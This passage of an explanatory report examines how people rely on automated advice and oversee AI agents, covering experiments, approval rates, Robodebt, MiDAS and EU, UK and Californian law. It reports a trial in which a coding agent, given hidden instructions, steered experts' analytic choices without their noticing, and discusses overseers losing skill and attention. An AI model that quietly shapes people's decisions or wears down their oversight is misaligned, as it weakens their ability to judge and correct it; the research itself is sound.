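Patients fared about the same in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

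Several things could explain why decisions improved but outcomes did not clearly improve. Failures were rare in both groups, and two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear. The experts also judged the quality of the records, and a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

The officers also often failed to follow sound advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 percent of them. The panel thought officers' decisions were unjustified in 15 of the 195 cases where they followed the advice in full, and in 701 of the 805 where they followed it only partly or not at all. Officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as what a patient could afford. Even so, underreliance was far more common than overreliance in this setting, where the advice was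 usually good.

### Which advice people follow

People can follow some outputs more readily than others, so calling a person trusting or distrustful can be misleading. In a Dutch experiment with 904 people, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed advice more readily when it fitted stereotypes about a group. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this preference for stereotype-consistent advice among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias, though the experiment could not test this.

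The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one piece of work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version of the task and 2 in the other. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had.

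When the mark was three points too harsh, teachers' own grades ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was three points too generous, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all four groups, teachers corrected a good part of the error on average.

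Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. That explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability after they had graded the work, and on average they rated it below a colleague's.

Advice can also change a decision when there is no right answer. In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, and their choices affected a real bonus. They then saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommended portfolio and could revise their own. On average, the group shown the aggressive portfolio made more aggressive final choices, and the gap between the two groups was about 37 percent of the gap between the two recommended portfolios.

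Eighty-one percent of participants revised their portfolio, and nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. Participants who wrongly believed their own portfolio was better than the recommended one changed it as much as others did, but less of that change was towards the recommendation.

The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable change in return relative to risk. Whether that was good for them depends on how much risk they wanted, so the 37 percent cannot count as either overreliance or underreliance. But the recommendation they saw was randomly assigned, and nobody told them that another model, given the same information, recommended something quite different.

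## Who decides when a system does the work and a person approves it

The employees in the pension experiment chose their own portfolios, but a randomly assigned recommendation shaped much of the result. An agent can have more influence, because it may gather the data, analyse them and write the conclusion before a person looks at anything.

### Formal authority and actual influence

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Real authority corresponds to actual influence, meaning how much of a decision's content a person or system determines.

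In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A manager who has found out picks the project. A manager who has not will accept the subordinate's proposal, as long as their interests are close enough, because picking blindly could end badly. The subordinate therefore settles the matter with probability

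(1 − E) × e.

If a manager properly investigates only 20 percent of the choices and a subordinate always has a proposal ready, the subordinate decides the other 80 percent, even though the manager could have refused every one.

A manager can reasonably sign without investigating if nearly all the proposals suit them and each investigation would take a day. Aghion and Tirole listed overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, and someone who supervises several fast agents faces both. The subordinates in their model have interests of their own, but the formula can also apply to software that has none, as long as the software always produces a proposal and the person has no other information.

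### Settling what there is to choose from

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that machines can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. They used a ten-level scale for choosing and acting. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 3 it narrows the options to a few. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

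An agent that helps a university adviser might divide the work like this:

| Function | What the agent does | What remains for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects grades and attendance from the records | Whatever the adviser happens to know about a student |
| Analysing | Ranks 1,000 students by risk and displays the top 40 | Judging the 40 on the screen |
| Choosing | Offers tutoring or a phone call for each | Picking one, or neither |
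| Acting | Sends the invitation after a click | Clicking, or not |

If a system ranks 1,000 students and shows an adviser 40 of them, an adviser who offers support to 20 has made 40 decisions. The ranking determined the outcome for the other 960. The adviser never turned those students down and may not know who they are. A student who mainly needs money will get tutoring or a phone call, because the list of support options did not include a grant.

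Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought designers could safely automate much of the gathering and analysis of information if the automation was reliable, but should be more cautious about automating risky choices. That is good advice when the analysis has one correct result, but an analysis that depends on judgment can largely determine the choice.

### An agent with a randomly assigned lean

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which the company's researchers tested this assumption. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a treatment or programme. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to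 evaluate a farm advice programme for a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The participants had to make four analytical decisions before reaching the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and a competent analyst could defend any of them.

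| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison between farms | Levels of productivity, after statistical adjustment | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

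The first choice alone could reverse the recommendation. Suppose the programme raises yields per hectare by 6 percent, partly because farmers spend 5 percent more on each hectare. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1 percent. The programme passes the board's test on the first measure and fails it on the second, although both calculations are correct.

In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

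On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, but some would have chosen that side anyway. Participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which is a better measure of the agent's influence. If the agent's preference determined 72 percent of the decisions and had no effect on the rest, half of the remaining 28 percent would still match it by chance, for a total of 86 percent.

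According to Cornelißen, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one on 77 percent of decisions, and on 39 percent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. IT之家 reports that neither research experience, self-rated skill, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. However, a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

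The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect. Participants recommended an option 17 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. The 82 percent figure is imprecise because only 50 people were spread over 16 combinations of leans. Still, the result makes sense, because the analytical choices determine whether the estimated gain passes the board's test. The agent could therefore have influenced the recommendation through those choices without ever mentioning it.

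Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. People can repeat a good argument after thinking it through, and when asked to justify a choice, they may see no reason to mention who suggested it. Still, a manager reading these justifications would usually have seen no sign that an agent had shaped the analysis.

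The trial had one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They had also instructed the agent to take sides, which companies do not normally do. But agents can favor certain options even without such instructions. When the researchers ran one without them, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

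The agent also seemed to help a great deal. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55 percent of analyses done without the agent and 6 percent of those done with it, and a median time of 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the unaided analyses came from outside that group. The coin flips made the groups with different leans comparable with each other, but not with the unaided analysts, so some of the gap may reflect differences in skill or effort. If even half of the gap is due to the agent, an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence would get many more faulty analyses.

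### Reliance without a right answer

None of the 86 percent can count as overreliance in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong. The standard approach, as Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, assumes that each decision has a correct answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI for safety research, describes harder tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A second person's opinion may not settle such cases.

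Random assignment can still show how much a system influenced a decision. To judge whether that was too much, we would want to know whether people would make the same choice after hearing the best case for each side, which the trial did not test. According to Cornelißen, the researchers traced the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. Another trial could give some participants both arguments. If those participants split roughly evenly whichever option the agent favoured, lack of information would explain much of the effect.

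An analyst may lose nothing by accepting one of two defensible methods, but the cooperative has more at stake, because the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on whether it cares more about output or expense. Its board should decide that, but an analyst who doesn't notice the question can't pass it on. Turner suggests that before signing an analysis, a person should be able to explain why the choices in it fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

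A user who specifies the question reduces the agent's discretion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested whether the framing of a request changed how an agent estimated the effect of an exposure on disease. With the model GLM-5.2, conclusions differed by 88 percentage points between requests that fitted the model's prior expectations and requests that went against them. The gap fell to 72 points when the request specified the total causal effect, and to 54 when it also identified which variables had been measured after the exposure. Adjusting for such variables can hide part of the effect. A user needs to know some statistics to give those instructions, and most of the gap remained even with them.

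### Ten approvals from one model

Organisations often ask several people to approve important work, because a mistake is less likely to get past all of them. This works best when their judgments are independent. If ten analysts were each equally likely to choose either of two methods, and chose independently, all ten would agree about 0.2 percent of the time. If they all used an agent that favoured the same method, and each followed it 86 percent of the time, as in the trial, all ten would agree about 22 percent of the time. Anyone unaware of the shared agent could mistake their agreement for strong evidence in favour of the method.

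The loss can be expressed as an effective number of independent opinions. With n opinions and an average correlation of r between them, it is

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r].

If one coin flip set the lean for all ten agents, and the analysts responded to it as in the trial, the correlation between any two analysts' choices would be 0.72 squared, or about 0.52. The ten opinions would then carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

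*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post based on the paper of that name, warns that errors in AI-produced research will be correlated because research agents share weights, training processes and data. Adding up their results as if each were separate evidence would make a conclusion look safer than it is. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers share this concern and warn of a false consensus if many teams use a model with the same default preferences. People share textbooks and teachers, so their opinions are never fully independent either, but agents from one model may share much more. A common method does make results easier to compare.

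### What an approver needs

An approval can stop an error only if the approver reads the relevant work, recognises the error, is able to refuse and can still prevent or undo the damage. The share of errors stopped is therefore

share read × share recognised × share refused × share still reversible,

where each share applies to the errors left by the step before. Suppose the approver reads half of the work, recognises 60 percent of the errors in it and refuses 90 percent of those, and 90 percent of the refusals come in time. The approval stops 24 percent of errors. Perfect knowledge would raise this to about 40 percent, and reading everything would raise it to 49 percent, if the approver read just as carefully.

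*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science who used an agent to complete the same hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker ones may have delegated more and also made more errors for other reasons. The result is compatible with the lower rate of flaws in the Anthropic study, which compared work with and without an agent rather than heavier and lighter use of one.

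An approver needs to know something about how the agent worked. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report on interviews with 17 scientists, explains that someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. An approver can't learn any of this from a finished chart.

Time may be what reviewers lack most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents that worked interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. An employee who did nothing but review would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees have started to build tools that monitor agents.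 Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies, but others may face the same shortage of attention as they adopt them. Oversight tools also take effort to use, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, warns of trade-offs between understanding a system and limiting the user's workload.

An approver's ability to refuse a system's work depends on their incentives as well as on having the option. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is usually also its overseer, and so has to check the work while wanting it finished. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override them, but someone whose employer rewards only speed has little reason to do so.

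The person must also be able to refuse before the system acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks about an irreversible action after taking it, the person has been notified but has no control. The paper recommends measuring how often overseers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether the system recovers, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

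### Skills that go unused

Once a system does the work, the people who approve it can lose the knowledge they need to judge it. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not automate, plus the tiring work of watching a machine that seldom fails. Without regular practice, they lose the skills they need when it does fail, so they need more training than before. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer makes decisions because people can't make them quickly or well enough, people will struggle to check those decisions as they happen.

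The 2025 Polish colonoscopy study suggests that this can happen to experienced doctors within months. The drop in adenoma detection was measured in 1,443 examinations done without AI, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not test whether the doctors had become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes.

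*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, but over a much shorter period. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, those who had AI help for about ten minutes with tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension did worse once it was removed, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic. The researchers suspect that people came to expect immediate answers, which would affect their effort before it affected their skill. People who give up sooner may also be worse at checking a system's work, though the trials did not test this.

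Mitchell and colleagues draw on such findings to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, and it asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. As users do less of the work themselves, they also become less able to judge it. Companies may then train later agents on users' approvals, which would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Tired overseers would approve these more readily, and their approvals would feed the next round of training.

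Some evidence supports the first steps of this argument, but the training loop is a prediction. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference makes it harder for people to adapt, but does not show that they will fail to. Not every lost skill matters for oversight. An engineer who has forgotten how to calculate square roots by hand can still notice that a bridge design is unsafe, but one who has never calculated a load may not.

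### Approving an agent's requests

In the newsletter *The AI Architect*, mvidmar reports that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, and describes the approval as an almost automatic click. mvidmar also reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made a mode without the approval step the default on several of its plans.

The 93 percent approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether people were careless. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests are harmless. A careful user who approves 95 percent of the harmless requests and 5 percent of the harmful ones will approve about 93 percent overall. A user who approves 93 percent of both kinds without reading them will have about the same overall rate. To distinguish the two users, we would need to know which requests were harmful and whether each user approved them.

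Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers evidence that users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic argues that a person can oversee an agent without approving every action, provided they can intervene when it matters.

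One reasonable defence of delegation is that reading a hundred harmless requests uses up attention the user may need for the one that could delete a database. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That drop is consistent with the agent needing less correction.

However, the data do not show that users intervened at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. In about 32 percent of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17 percent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also come from Anthropic's own product, and Claude classified the interactions.

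Across the company's wider service, only 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so a person can often correct a mistake later. At that rate, though, a long task with several hundred actions could include a few that can't be undone. Approval is most useful before those actions, because interrupting the agent afterward wouldn't reverse them.

When Claude Code stopped of its own accord, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was to ask the person to choose between approaches it had proposed. Hamamoto's *An Introduction to Agent Engineering* (2026) reports that in a separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80 percent of the execution decisions. However, a choice of statistical method can look like execution and still decide whether a programme survives. A count of who made each decision can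 also miss the agent's influence. In the farm trial, a coin settled most of the analytical decisions, although the participants formally made all of them.

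## Public decisions made on automated outputs, and what the law requires

Someone who lives on public benefits may face a demand for money because a computer found a discrepancy, and can't switch to a different agency the way a company that doubts an agent's analysis can commission another. Australia and Michigan both automated the work of staff who used to investigate such discrepancies, and then wrongly accused large numbers of people. Laws on automated decisions mostly try to prevent such failures by requiring human involvement, so their value depends on how well the people involved can do the job.

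### How averaging invented income

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme now known as Robodebt. Its software compared the income that people on benefits had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. By law, a person's benefit depended on their actual income each fortnight, but an employer's report might give only a total for the financial year. The software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named, a method called income averaging.

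Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earns nothing and receives benefits in the second half. She declares this correctly, but her employer reports only the annual total.

| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 each | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 each | A$13,000 |

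The software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. Suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. She would then appear to have been overpaid A$400 each fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, although she owes nothing. The department added a 10 percent penalty to such debts.

The annual total in this example is correct, but it is a poor guide to fortnightly income unless earnings are steady. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes an analysis of government data by Professor Whiteford, who had warned about averaging in 2017. Almost no earners in the data had completely stable earnings.

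### How the burden of proof moved

The department already used the comparison with tax records before the scheme began. The overview from the Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes the older procedure. Each year, the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more precise pay records. The department might raise a debt only after these checks.

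Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, the old procedure would have taken more than 43 years to get through them. The government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases.

The department therefore treated an unexplained discrepancy as a debt unless the recipient could prove otherwise. Recipients had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

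People could be given a false debt whether they failed to respond or cooperated honestly. Those who had moved house, or did not understand the letter, got a debt by default. The department could have foreseen this, because only about 40 percent of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. Others logged on and confirmed their employer's figure, which was right for the year, but were not warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

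A discrepancy can be a good reason to investigate even if most discrepancies are innocent, because an investigator who finds nothing loses only some time. Once the department dropped the investigation, a false positive meant that an innocent person received a bill. By the threshold formula, acting requires stronger evidence when false positives do more harm. But under Robodebt the department acted on weaker evidence, because it no longer singled out the most suspicious files or checked the figures with employers.

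### Who could have stopped it

The Royal Commission's overview shows that many people had the chance to stop the scheme.

| Date | Warning or check | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The Department of Human Services continued to develop the scheme |
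| February 2015 | A briefing told the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need a change in the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported on the scheme | The report endorsed the scheme's rules, and ministers cited it as proof that the scheme was legal |
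| Before 2019 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejected averaging | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped raising debts this way in November |

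Robodebt is a poor example of automation bias. Some officials may have trusted the averages, but others had read, before the scheme began, that averaging could produce wrong debts. The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew of the legal advice and failed to ask why the Cabinet proposal contradicted it.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it examined, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

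According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts, and it paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. After the Royal Commission published documents that the claimants had never seen, the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The court approved this second settlement in June 2026.

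The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. The whole package of measures was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

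### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013 to process unemployment claims. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of those cases found that 93 percent had been wrongly flagged.

An earlier report by Michigan Public (2016) cites a different figure from the state's Auditor General, who found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Neither figure necessarily applies to all 53,633 cases, because the state reviewed only some of them and people who appeal are probably innocent more often than people who do not. But both point to an extremely high error rate.

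As in Australia, the accused had to disprove the accusation. They had 30 days to contest a finding, but many never received notice of it. If they missed the deadline, the state could take up to four times the amount in dispute from their wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed the system to work without human oversight and later awarded a $78 million contract for a replacement.

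Neither government's mistakes depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of its automation as "extremely rigid" business rules. In Michigan, Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* points to a data-import fault that meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed, and a better prediction model would not have supplied the missing records.

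### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and protects the person's rights, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

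The word "solely" seems to make the law easy to avoid. If a company produces a score and a bank clerk then refuses the loan, the company can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, decided whether to grant loans.

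The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score to decide whether to make a contract, producing the score is itself an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency that produced the score would not have to explain it, and the bank could not do so because it generally lacks the information. The court based its ruling on the score's actual influence rather than the bank's formal authority, Aghion and Tirole's term for the right to decide within an organisation.

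The judgment does not ban credit scores, since one of the three exceptions may still apply. It also sets no percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score may be following the score, or may have examined the applicants carefully and reached the same conclusion. Comparing similar applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off would help distinguish these two cases. If refusals rise sharply just below the cut-off, the bank is probably following the score.

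The ruling also makes an agency's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could count as a decision if one lender follows it almost automatically, but only as evidence if another lender makes its own enquiries.

### What the person must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

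Just knowing that an automated aid is imperfect may not do much to prevent overtrust. The students in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment knew their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

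Even then, the AI Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. The Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it can apply to decisions made by simple division as well as those made by a neural network.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. But the Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health data, an organisation may generally automate it fully if it informs the people affected and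 lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California's privacy regulator sets a more concrete test for human involvement. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a state agency running a system like MiDAS.

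| Rule | When it applies | The person's role | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including some scores | Intervenes, usually when the affected person asks | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Understands, interprets, overrides and stops the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes when the affected person asks | In force |
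| California's privacy rules | Businesses that replace or substantially replace human decisions | Interprets the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. An official could formally satisfy California's test and still accept most wrong outputs, as many trained clinicians did in experiments. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that such legal requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight depends first on how an organisation arranges the work, and then on what the screen looks like.

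### The case against relying on human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that such policies can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input.

Green starts from the premise that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Besides the research on automation bias, Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also applies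 Bainbridge's point about automation to governments, which adopt a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it.

This evidence shows that human oversight is unreliable, but an unreliable check can still be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The judges, like those in the New York bail study, may have had aims that the tool did not measure.

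The premise is weakest when the person can obtain facts that the system lacks. Australia's compliance officers could require the employer to provide pay records, so they did not have to guess whether an averaged figure was plausible. Green defines human oversight as judgment at the moment a system produces a particular output, and most of the cited research concerns people evaluating predictions, so it is weaker evidence about people who investigate. But the person must also be free to investigate. In the manual version of Robodebt that the department ran before the online system opened, staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt when nobody replied.

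Green then argues that a promise of human oversight leads courts and officials to accept systems they should question. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

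The contradiction is less complete than Green suggests, because a score could leave Loomis's sentence unchanged and still alter someone else's. The stronger point is that the court had serious doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and a judge's discretion improves neither. But Green relies on individual cases and does not measure how often governments would have abandoned a system if they could not promise human oversight. Robodebt and MiDAS both went ahead even though their designers wanted as little human involvement as possible.

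Green concludes that governments should rely on institutional oversight rather than human oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the task and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green accepts that better training and design may improve human oversight, but doubts they can remove its flaws.

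Robodebt is a useful test of this proposal because the scheme did pass through institutions. Cabinet approved it, and the Ombudsman's report then gave false reassurance about it, as Green says human overseers do. Both had received misleading information. A public justification would have been harder to get past outside experts, since any account of the calculation would have had to mention averaging. Still, institutional review can fail much as an individual's review does if the reviewers depend on the agency for their facts.

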